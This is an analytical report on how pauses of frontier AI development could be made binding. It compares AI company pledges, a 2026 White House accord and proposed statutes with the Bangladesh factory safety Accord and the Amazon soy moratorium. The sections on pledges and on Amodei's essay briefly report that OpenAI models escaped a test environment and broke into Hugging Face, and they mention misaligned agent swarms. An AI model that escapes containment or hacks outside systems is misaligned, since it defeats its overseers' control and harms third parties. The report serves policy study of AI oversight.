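# Binding commitments between competing firms, and what they teach about pausing frontier AI

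## What makes a pause binding, and what AI companies have agreed

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training an AI model or releasing one. Under pacing, the work continues but models gain capability more slowly. A company can do either voluntarily, but it can then end the restraint whenever it wants. A commitment is binding if someone else can punish a breach, or ask a court or an arbitrator to correct it.

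Frontier AI developers are the few companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026, leaders at four of these companies came out in favour of slower progress, but none of the four can trust any rival to slow down too. Competing clothing brands, soy traders, cigarette makers and banks have all worked under various restraints, and their experience is probably the best evidence on what would hold AI companies to a pause. The evidence is imperfect because none of those industries made a product that helps build its own successor.

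### Why a company waits for its rivals

Suppose two developers of equal strength both think a six-month pause would be prudent. If both pause, each keeps its place in the market and gets six months of safety research. If only one pauses, it loses customers and staff to the other and gains little safety, because its rival may build the dangerous model anyway. So a company can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to go first. Experts gave Fortune much the same account in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so developers want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

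What a company needs before it will pause depends on what it would do if it were certain its rival had stopped. In what game theorists call an assurance game, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, so doubt is the only obstacle, and good inspection removes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather continue while the other pauses, so inspection without punishment would only reveal who cheated. Public statements cannot settle which game the AI companies are in, because a company that plans to continue has an incentive to sound like one that would keep its word. It is therefore safer to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma, with penalties as well as inspection.

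### The price of breaking a promise

Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that somebody detects the breach, F the penalty that follows, and L the future benefit the company loses when its partners stop cooperating with it. Cheating brings in G for certain and costs F + L with probability p. On average it is therefore worth G − p × (F + L), and a company that cares only about money keeps its promise when that figure is negative:

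p × (F + L) > G

Suppose a breach would gain a firm $10 billion and has an even chance of being detected, in which case the firm would pay a penalty F and lose $2 billion of benefit. To deter the breach, 0.5 × (F + 2) must exceed 10, so the penalty has to be above $18 billion. The penalty needed falls to a little over $9 billion if inspectors catch nine breaches in ten, and rises to more than $98 billion if they catch only one in ten.

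The $10 billion figure is an illustration, and it may be far too low for a leading AI company. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a secret training run added 5 percent to that, G would be $70 billion. With p and L as before, the penalty would have to exceed $138 billion, which a company's board would be unlikely to accept in a contract.

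Taking back the gain is another way to satisfy the condition. If a court can order the company to withdraw the model early enough to wipe out the whole gain, a company caught cheating loses G as well as F and L. The condition becomes p × (F + L + G) > G, and in the original example the necessary penalty drops from $18 billion to $8 billion. A court is unlikely to recover the whole gain in AI, because engineers would keep what they learned from a forbidden training run. Still, an enforceable order to stop can deter cheating as a very large fine does, on terms companies might accept.

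The formula leaves out fear. If a company thinks an unsafe model could ruin it along with everyone else, its G is smaller than a financial calculation would show. But if it expects the first developer of some capability to win the whole market, its G is so large that no plausible fine will match it.

### Who can enforce what

F is zero unless somebody has the power to impose it, and commitments differ mainly in who that somebody is.

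A pledge is a public promise with no other party to it. Customers, employees and newspapers can shame a company that breaks one, and a consumer protection agency might treat a false promise as deception, but nobody can sue simply to enforce it. The company usually judges for itself whether the conditions of its pledge have been met. OpenAI, for instance, has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of risk in its safety policy. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the models might have reached that tier, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

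The parties to a contract can enforce it in court or, if they have agreed to it, through arbitration, a private hearing whose result the courts will enforce. The usual remedy is money. A consent decree begins as a settlement of a lawsuit, but the judge enters it as the court's own order, so the opposing side (often a government) can ask the judge to punish a breach as contempt of court. A regulator can issue an order without the company's consent, using powers it already holds, and can back it with fines or the loss of a licence. A statute covers every company within the jurisdiction, including ones founded after the legislature passed it. Agencies and prosecutors enforce it, and sometimes private citizens can too.

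Only government orders and statutes can bind a competitor that stays out of an agreement and is free to profit from the others' restraint. The US government has already used this kind of power on American frontier developers. In the early summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, as Nolan recounted. These interruptions show that the government can halt a frontier model when it wants to, although they applied to particular models, not the whole industry, and had few published rules behind them.

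### A scheme for pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is still the most detailed design for a joint pause. Its five-step scheme ties the pause to dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things such as find security holes in software or help develop a biological weapon.

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
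2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
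5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might sensibly be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The trigger separates this scheme from a general moratorium, which pauses a whole industry whatever any single model can do. It is also the least developed part of the scheme. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. A lawyer for a company ordered to pause would start by disputing those two terms. The definitions are harder to settle than the principle, which experts broadly support. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 respondents thought developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

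They described four versions, which differ in who holds the power at each stage.

| Version | Who alerts the other developers | Who monitors and enforces | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No one in particular; results become public | No one; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
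| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regarded voluntary pausing as the easiest version to achieve but the least valuable. They doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement, and pointed out that a company that did could keep working and pay damages, since courts in many countries are reluctant to force a party to perform a contract. They proposed a penalty tied to revenue and large enough to make a breach prohibitively expensive. They also suggested that cloud computing providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a company that ignored one, which, unlike a fine, would stop the forbidden work directly.

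They favoured a shared auditor for the near term, with a legal duty to follow eventually. An auditor that tests everybody applies one standard, sees breaches that competitors cannot see, and spares the companies from discussing output with each other, which competition law restricts. But the auditor gets its power from the companies it may have to stop. A commentator who answered the paper online thought a single auditor unlikely to last, because auditing is profitable, new firms would enter, and developers would drift towards the most lenient. An auditor that ordered a pause could also expect its client to sue.

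Another risk is manipulation. A leading developer could trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledged, and where there are several auditors, a lagging developer might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that transparent testing and whistleblowers would keep both honest.

The design had no track record. Alaga and Schuett said that no empirical evidence yet supported its benefits, only plausibility arguments. The online commentator asked for case studies from other industries and research into how to write strongly binding contracts, both of which would help.

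### What the companies agreed in 2026

Employees made the first big move. On 28 July 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that automate AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause,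 not a pause itself.

Six weeks later the executives went further. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might attempt. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, and Anthropic committed itself only to this step. The second was common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, which he thought would need some government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

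*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by seven that evening, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had written "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also endorsed the direction. Their social media posts set no rate of progress and no date, but chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit over them within a week. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing at once without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose the whole effort as a bid for regulatory capture. This challenge is unfair to a company in an assurance game, which can rationally wait until it is confident that others will slow down too, but it is a reasonable test of a company that claims to be willing to accept the disadvantages of slowing down.

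Sacks also warned that China would catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because beyond that point the projects that haven't slowed down pull ahead. Alaga and Schuett had called this worry overblown in 2023, partly because they expected pauses to be short. Amodei had in mind a gain of perhaps a year or two, and the objection is much stronger over that length of time.

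On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the text, which runs to about a page. The signatories commit to four layers of control. First, a company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that those controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make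 sure the company fixes the problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

Those terms don't oblige any company to stop or slow anything. They name no test result or incident that would start a pause, no regulator, and no penalty. A signatory that suspects another of cheating has no procedure to invoke. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters that it was "a start". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In the formula, F is therefore zero and everything depends on L. The nearest thing to a threat is the signatories' concession that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

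Anthropic has gone further on inspection than the accord does. It announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, now had much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. The team has six members, who may publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

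Anthropic had no veto over METR's broad conclusions, but it could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, opens by describing what was missing. Anthropic used its right to redact on a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That is far better than silence, but a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would still have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. Embedded evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody notices a breach, but do not change F. Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent, but bank examiners answer to an agency with legal powers, whereas METR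 can only publish its findings.

### Amodei's proposals for a statute

On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. The principles he set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would apply to every frontier developer in the United States, whether or not it agreed to them. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would aim to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own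 capabilities without human involvement; one possible form is a waiting period before a much more capable model may work on its successors. The last principle is to moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal training matters most for a pause, because a company can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. It remains unclear how anyone would measure the rate of progress or how large a penalty would be. Amodei does not want a general stop, which he still calls infeasible and undesirable.

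Amodei's case for compulsion, in the passage Stanton quoted, is that even if most developers operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger everyone. Yet Anthropic has accepted some delay on its own, which the theory says a lone company will not do. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Evidently a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks or a couple of months while its rivals carry on. But no one outside Anthropic could have compelled that delay or could stop the company from cutting it short. The kind of statute Amodei proposes would also relieve Anthropic of a disadvantage it has so far chosen to bear alone, which is a reason to read his proposals carefully, but not to dismiss them.

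Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto whatever passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. American frontier developers currently have pledges, a morally binding accord and one company's evaluators, but no commitment to slow down that a competitor could enforce.

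### Six questions for any restraint

Factories, soybeans and bank balance sheets have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. Six questions cover most of what matters, and most of these relate to a term in the formula.

1. Whom does the restraint bind? A promise by a parent company may leave its subsidiaries, suppliers or cloud providers free to do the forbidden work.
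2. What triggers it? A death or a failed test is hard to argue with. A judgement that the company makes about itself is easy to postpone.
3. How does anyone discover a breach? The answer sets p, and it depends on who pays the inspectors and what they may publish.
4. What does a breach cost? This is F, together with any power to take back the gain.
5. What happens to non-signers? If they may sell what the signers hold back, the temptation G grows for as long as the restraint lasts.
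6. How does it end? As a fixed closing date approaches, there is less future cooperation left to lose, so L shrinks and cheating becomes more attractive. A restraint with no exit avoids that problem, but few companies will sign one.

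## Factory safety in Bangladesh, a contract enforced by arbitration

On 23 April 2013, workers at Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building of garment factories outside Dhaka, raised the alarm about cracks in the walls. Managers told them the building was safe. It collapsed the next morning and killed 1,134 people, most of them women, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*.

The brands that sold clothes made in such buildings did not own them. They bought from independent suppliers, often through agents, and each had a reason to leave safety to somebody else, since paying for fire doors and stronger columns would raise its costs above those of a competitor that didn't. Three weeks after the collapse, a first group of brands agreed a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, with IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, two international trade union federations based in Switzerland.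 More than 40 companies had signed by 23 May and 67 by 4 July, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), and by 2016 there were over 200. Four Bangladeshi union federations also signed. The unions were full parties to the contract, with the same right as any brand to enforce it.

### What the brands promised

Each brand sorted its Bangladeshi suppliers into three tiers. Factories in the first tier, which made roughly 30 percent of the brand's output, had to accept inspections, repairs and fire safety training. The second tier covered the brand's other major or long-term suppliers and brought the total to at least about 65 percent of output. These factories had to accept inspections and repairs. Occasional suppliers, in the third tier, faced only a limited initial inspection for serious hazards.

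A steering committee ran the scheme, with three seats for brands, three for unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a safety inspector, who directed the engineers. The current version of the contract, the International Accord (2023), defines independence: the chief safety officer may not work for any company, union or factory, and the committee may not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports. The public can read every inspection report and its repair plan, but the contract keeps confidential which brands buy from which factory.

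A brand had two main duties once the inspector found a hazard. It had to require the factory to make the repairs by a set deadline, and it had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. It could meet the second duty through its prices, a loan, a joint investment or a direct payment.

If a factory refuses to cooperate, the brand must give it notice, then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. Under the current text, the chief safety officer publicly names any factory that has become ineligible to produce for signatories. A factory that keeps refusing therefore risks losing all its signatory customers at once, rather than just one. This is probably the harshest sanction in the scheme, and it falls on the supplier rather than the brand.

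The contract also provides for stoppages. When a factory closes for safety reasons or repairs, brands must require it to go on paying its workers for up to six months. Workers may also refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believe is unsafe. Both rules matter because workers who lose their wages when a building closes have a reason not to report hazards.

Disputes went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal the decision to arbitration. National courts would enforce the result under the New York Convention, a treaty that requires most countries to recognise arbitration awards made abroad.

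### The two cases of 2016

The arbitration clause was badly drafted. It did not name a legal seat for the arbitration, a governing law, an institution to run the case or anyone to choose an arbitrator if the parties could not agree. Two days after the date on the contract, the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) warned that courts might enforce only an arbitrator's award, so a party that won before the committee might have to appeal just to get an enforceable decision. The post guessed that the parties would manage despite the clause's flaws, and they did.

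IndustriALL and UNI charged each of two global brands with failing to make its suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. The committee investigated both cases and deadlocked. In the second case, the three union representatives found merit in the charge and the three brand representatives found none, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The unions went to arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. They asked for a declaration of breach, an order to put the cost of repairs into escrow, hazard pay for the workers, legal costs and interest.

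Levine, who had been the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast recount in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2020) that the parties filled most of the gaps in the clause themselves. The parties chose The Hague as the seat, a standard set of United Nations arbitration rules, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body that administers such cases, as the registry. They never agreed on the governing law. The brands argued for Bangladeshi law and the unions for Dutch law. A less cooperative respondent could have disputed each of these points for months.

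The brands contested the tribunal's jurisdiction, arguing that the contract allowed an appeal only from a decision and that a committee that could not reach a majority had not made one. If the tribunal had agreed, any three representatives of either side could have blocked every case by voting together. The three arbitrators rejected the objection on 4 September 2017. They found that the contract did not prescribe what a decision had to contain, and thought the 21-day limit ruled out an elaborate procedure. The committee had in any case investigated, met the brands, discussed the charges and recorded an outcome in writing.

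The tribunal compromised on confidentiality by allowing publication of basic facts and redacted orders but keeping the brands' names confidential. The unions had wanted the names and the case documents published. The brands had wanted even the existence of the arbitrations kept secret, and argued that disclosure alone could irreparably damage their reputations. The tribunal noted that the Accord published information about factories without disclosing which brands used them.

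Both cases settled before the tribunal ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract. The first settled on 15 December 2017, and its terms remain confidential. The second settled on 17 January 2018, about two months before the scheduled hearing. The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that the unions use to support supply chain workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had done what the settlements required of them.

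Pressure from the second case seems to have sped up repairs even before the settlement, though unevenly. When the unions filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had completed the required repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from completing about 50 percent of its repairs to more than 90 percent, but many others were still near 50. IndustriALL, which was a party to the case, credits it with the improvement, but some of those repairs might have happened anyway.

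### What a breach cost

Two million dollars over 150 factories is about $13,000 each. The money went to repairs that the brand had already promised to make affordable, so the settlement mostly made it meet an existing obligation late. In the incentive condition, that takes back part of the gain G but leaves the penalty F close to zero, so cheating is still profitable on average if some breaches go unnoticed. The other deterrents are legal fees and the loss of future goodwill, L, but the confidentiality ruling protected both brands from much of that loss.

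Companies cannot remedy this by writing a large penalty into the contract, because American courts will not enforce one. They may agree in advance on the damages for a breach, in what lawyers call a liquidated damages clause, but the sum must be reasonable in light of the loss and the difficulty of proving it. If a court finds that the parties set the sum to frighten each other into compliance, it treats the clause as a penalty and ignores it. The injured party must then prove its actual loss.

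When one company breaks a safety agreement, its competitors can often prove very little loss. Suppose two retailers promise each other not to buy from condemned factories, with $50 million payable on breach, and one of them buys from such a factory anyway to save $1 million. The other may have lost a few sales to a slightly cheaper shirt, though it might struggle to prove even that. The workers in the building are the ones in real danger, but they are not parties to the contract, and damages cover only the claimant's loss. Courts are more flexible about the agreed sum when a loss is hard to measure, but a judge is unlikely to accept $50 million as an estimate of a few lost sales. The penalty tied to revenue that Alaga and Schuett proposed for AI developers would face the same difficulty in an American court.

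Choosing another country's law can help. Dutch law, which governs the current Accord, permits penalty clauses, although a judge can reduce one that is plainly unfair. An American court has fewer grounds for refusing to enforce a foreign arbitration award than it would have if it were hearing the contract dispute itself, but it can still refuse for reasons of public policy.

The Accord avoided most of this problem because the brands had promised to take certain steps, not to pay a fixed sum if they failed. The unions could ask the tribunal to make the brand put the cost of the sprinklers in escrow, without having to show that the delay in installing them had cost IndustriALL money. Arbitrators usually have wide freedom over remedies, but the cases settled, so nobody knows whether these three would have granted the escrow order.

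### Who had a reason to sue

Sceptics argue that competitors will rarely enforce agreements against each other. A firm that sues pays the legal fees but shares the benefit with every other member, and it helps set a precedent that someone may later use against it. The Accord supports this view. More than 200 brands had signed by the time the arbitrations began, but unions brought both cases.

The brands had a commercial reason to complain. Several brands often buy from the same factory, so one that does not press for repairs or help pay for them leaves the others to do it. A brand that neglects its own suppliers can also buy more cheaply than one that doesn't. Yet in the second case all three brand representatives voted for the accused company. They may have sincerely thought the charge was weak, and no tribunal ever found otherwise. Nor did the brands' side defend the companies on every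 point. The brand and union investigators agreed that the second company had no systematic way of managing its duties under the Accord until early 2016, and in the first case they agreed that the company was responsible for the acts of a former subsidiary. The committee also told the unions that they were free to go to arbitration, so the brands' representatives were willing to let someone else enforce the contract, though not to enforce it themselves.

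IndustriALL and UNI were better placed to enforce the contract. They represented people who worked in the buildings, and they held half the voting seats on the committee that received the inspectors' findings. As parties to the contract, they could bring a claim without first showing a lost sale. After the ruling on jurisdiction, they could take a claim to arbitration without the vote of any brand.

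The unions still needed lawyers. The American firm Covington & Burling represented them without charge, and each side had to deposit €75,000 per case towards the tribunal's costs, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). Covington (2018) called the settlements proof that arbitration is "a real and effective means" of resolving such disputes. That is a fair description for a claimant who has free counsel and can wait. The contract lasted five years. The first case took 17 months to settle and the second took 15, so a six-month pause would have ended before either settlement.

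### Repairs, and a rival scheme without unions

By January 2018, factories had fixed 83 percent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections, and 500 of the roughly 1,800 factories had completed at least 90 percent of their repairs. By April 2023, the factories had fixed 91 percent of the original hazards, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Safety Remediation Progress* (2023). The council took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020.

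At 30 June 2026, inspectors had verified repairs for 81 percent of 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, and factories reported that another 7 percent were ready for checking, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The verified rate is lower than in 2023. Hazards from later inspections do not explain the drop, because the rate for the original ones is also 81 percent. The revised method that the council began using in January 2026 is a more likely explanation, so the 2023 and 2026 figures should not be read as a trend.

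Averages like these also make the factories look safer than they are, because a factory can repair most of the items on its list and still lack the equipment that matters most in a fire. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) shows that only 655 of 1,881 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection by November 2025. The unions had expected factories to complete all the necessary work by May 2018. Fire alarms and sprinklers were the main obstacle.

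It is harder to say how much of the progress came from the Accord. After the collapse, the government of Bangladesh and the International Labour Organization inspected about 1,500 factories that the brands' schemes did not cover. Just Style, citing an official labour inspection report for 2020–21, reported that the factories still active had made 48 percent of their repairs. The gap between these factories and the Accord's is large, but this is not a controlled comparison. Factories that sell to global brands tend to be bigger and richer, and the Accord could expel its worst performers, which may raise the average among those that stay. To isolate the contract's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar factories inside and outside the scheme.

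A more revealing comparison is with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies founded in 2013 as an alternative to the Accord. The Alliance also inspected factories and could suspend those that failed to make repairs, but no trade union was a party to it, so IndustriALL could not have taken a member company to arbitration. The Alliance covered about 600 factories and closed in 2018 after they had completed 90 percent of their repairs, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*.

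That result is some evidence against IndustriALL's argument that binding agreements succeed where voluntary codes and self-regulation do not. A factory has much the same reason to install fire doors whether its customers have signed an agreement with a union or only with each other, provided they will stop buying from it if it doesn't. Shared inspections and the threat of losing many customers at once may explain most of the progress under both schemes. The right to arbitrate was useful for a narrower problem, brands that signed and then neglected their duties. The Alliance also had an easier job in one respect, because it had a third as many factories to repair as the Accord.

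### Renewal, and the brands that stayed out

The first Accord ran for five years. Its replacement, which took effect in 2018, fixed the arbitration clause by naming The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and Dutch law. Factory owners in Bangladesh then brought legal challenges that threatened to stop the Accord from operating there, and in June 2020 its local work passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, in which the owners have a say alongside brands and unions. The contract between the brands and the global unions continued. A 26-month International Accord followed in September 2021. Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021) reports that 77 brands signed up in its first days. The parties extended the model to Pakistan in 2023 and negotiated the present agreement that November.

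The accord had 300 signatories by September 2026, more than any earlier version, according to the International Accord (2026). The signatories buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, from factories with over 3.4 million workers. Membership is cheap for a large retailer. The framework agreement sets a company's annual contribution between $250 and $100,000, and the country programmes charge additional fees. Repairs cost far more, and the factories pay for them with whatever help the brands agree to give.

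No brand has to join. When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal at the start of 2026, four companies that buy there, including Hugo Boss and the Polish retailer LPP, indicated that they would not sign. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* called this "completely unacceptable", but the union has no contract with them to enforce. A company that has not signed can buy from factories that signatories have helped to repair, and from those that signatories have dropped but the local authorities have not closed. A signatory can also escape its duties if it stops buying from the country concerned.

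The present agreement expires on 31 December 2026 but renews automatically until the end of 2029 unless one side gave written notice at least 90 days before, by the beginning of October. In April IndustriALL expected a renegotiation and worried that brands might use it to weaken the terms. Earlier renewals had been slow and sometimes precarious, because each agreement lapsed unless the brands signed a new one. With automatic renewal, a brand can no longer let the contract lapse by dragging out the talks.

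## The Amazon soy moratorium, a pause agreed by rival traders

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. That July, two Brazilian trade associations announced that for two years their members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The members handled 90 percent of the soy produced there (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*). The members renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. It lasted until January 2026.

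The moratorium was a voluntary commitment that traders made under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, and the Brazilian government later endorsed it (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). It had no equivalent of the Bangladesh Accord's arbitration clause. A trader that broke its word might lose those buyers but faced no fine. In the incentive condition, F was therefore zero, and compliance depended on L, the future business that a defector would lose.

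Farmers made no commitment under the moratorium. Brazil's Forest Code allows landowners in the Amazon to clear 20 percent of a property, and they could still do so, but the moratorium made soy from the cleared land hard to sell.

The original cut-off date was 24 July 2006. The traders later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's 2012 Forest Code. One date for both sets of rules was simpler to check, but the change also let traders buy soy from land that farmers had cleared during the moratorium's first two years, so farmers who had ignored the moratorium from the start did better than those who had obeyed it.

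### How the traders found banned soy

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields and laid them over the government's deforestation maps. It checked only clearings of more than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. Those limits still covered 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

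The group used a public registry of rural properties to match fields to their owners, and it sent people to visit some farms. It then produced an annual list of offending farms, which every trader had to consult before buying. According to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*, independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists each year. A trader could therefore check on its rivals without seeing their books.

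A farm on the list lost access to the buyers of 90 percent of the region's soy. It could still sell to other buyers or raise cattle, but few farmers risked breaking the ban. Heilmayr and colleagues report that the working group had found only 64,316 hectares of soy planted in violation, or 1.4 percent of all the soy grown in the Amazon.

### What happened to new soy fields

High compliance with a rule doesn't prove that the rule changed anything. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) compares the land farmers used for new soy fields before and after the agreement. In the two years before it, nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares in the meantime. Farmers had expanded onto pasture and other land that was already clear.

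A before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused this striking change. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 to 4,500 square kilometres a year, and the fall began two years before the moratorium. The government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and restricting credit to farmers who broke forest rules. Gibbs and colleagues did not try to estimate how much forest the moratorium had saved.

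Heilmayr and colleagues did, five years later. They took advantage of two limits on the ban: it applied to soy but not to other uses of land, and to the Amazon but not to the Cerrado, the savanna next to it. They sampled satellite data at points two kilometres apart and asked how the annual rate of deforestation had changed after 2006 on four kinds of land: Amazon land suitable for soy, Amazon land unsuitable for soy, and the same two kinds in the Cerrado. With Δ for the change in each rate, the estimate is

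effect = (Δ Amazon suitable − Δ Amazon unsuitable) − (Δ Cerrado suitable − Δ Cerrado unsuitable)

The first bracket removes anything that affected the whole Amazon, such as tougher policing. The second removes anything that affected soy land everywhere, such as a fall in the price of soy. In the Amazon, the rate on suitable land fell by 0.98 percentage points relative to unsuitable land. In the Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply, it fell by 0.42 points. The difference is a reduction of 0.56 points. Heilmayr and colleagues preferred a single regression on all the data points, which put the reduction at 0.66 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

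The moratorium saved an estimated 18,000 square kilometres of forest between 2006 and 2016, give or take 9,000. Clearing on the affected land was about 35 percent lower than it would have been without the moratorium. But the moratorium accounts for only a quarter of the fall in deforestation on that land since 2002. Public policy and market changes probably explain most of the rest.

The method assumes that, without the moratorium, deforestation rates on the four kinds of land would have kept following similar trends. Nobody can test that directly, but the similar trends before 2006 support the assumption. The causal claim is more convincing because the ban's effect varied with monitoring and registration. Where the working group did not monitor and the farm was not in the public registry, the ban had no detectable effect. Where one of the two was in place, the deforestation rate fell by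 about 1.15 points, and where both were, by 1.53. Registration had no detectable effect where the ban did not operate. Some of this may be selection, since farmers who intended to comply had more reason to register. But the incentive condition also implies this pattern, because the loss of a market deters nobody if p, the chance of detection, is close to zero.

The Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation argues in a study that the moratorium did not reduce deforestation, and a farm lobby has used it in court. Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil (2026) disputed the study's methods. Heilmayr and colleagues have the better evidence, though their margin of error allows for as little as 9,000 square kilometres of avoided deforestation.

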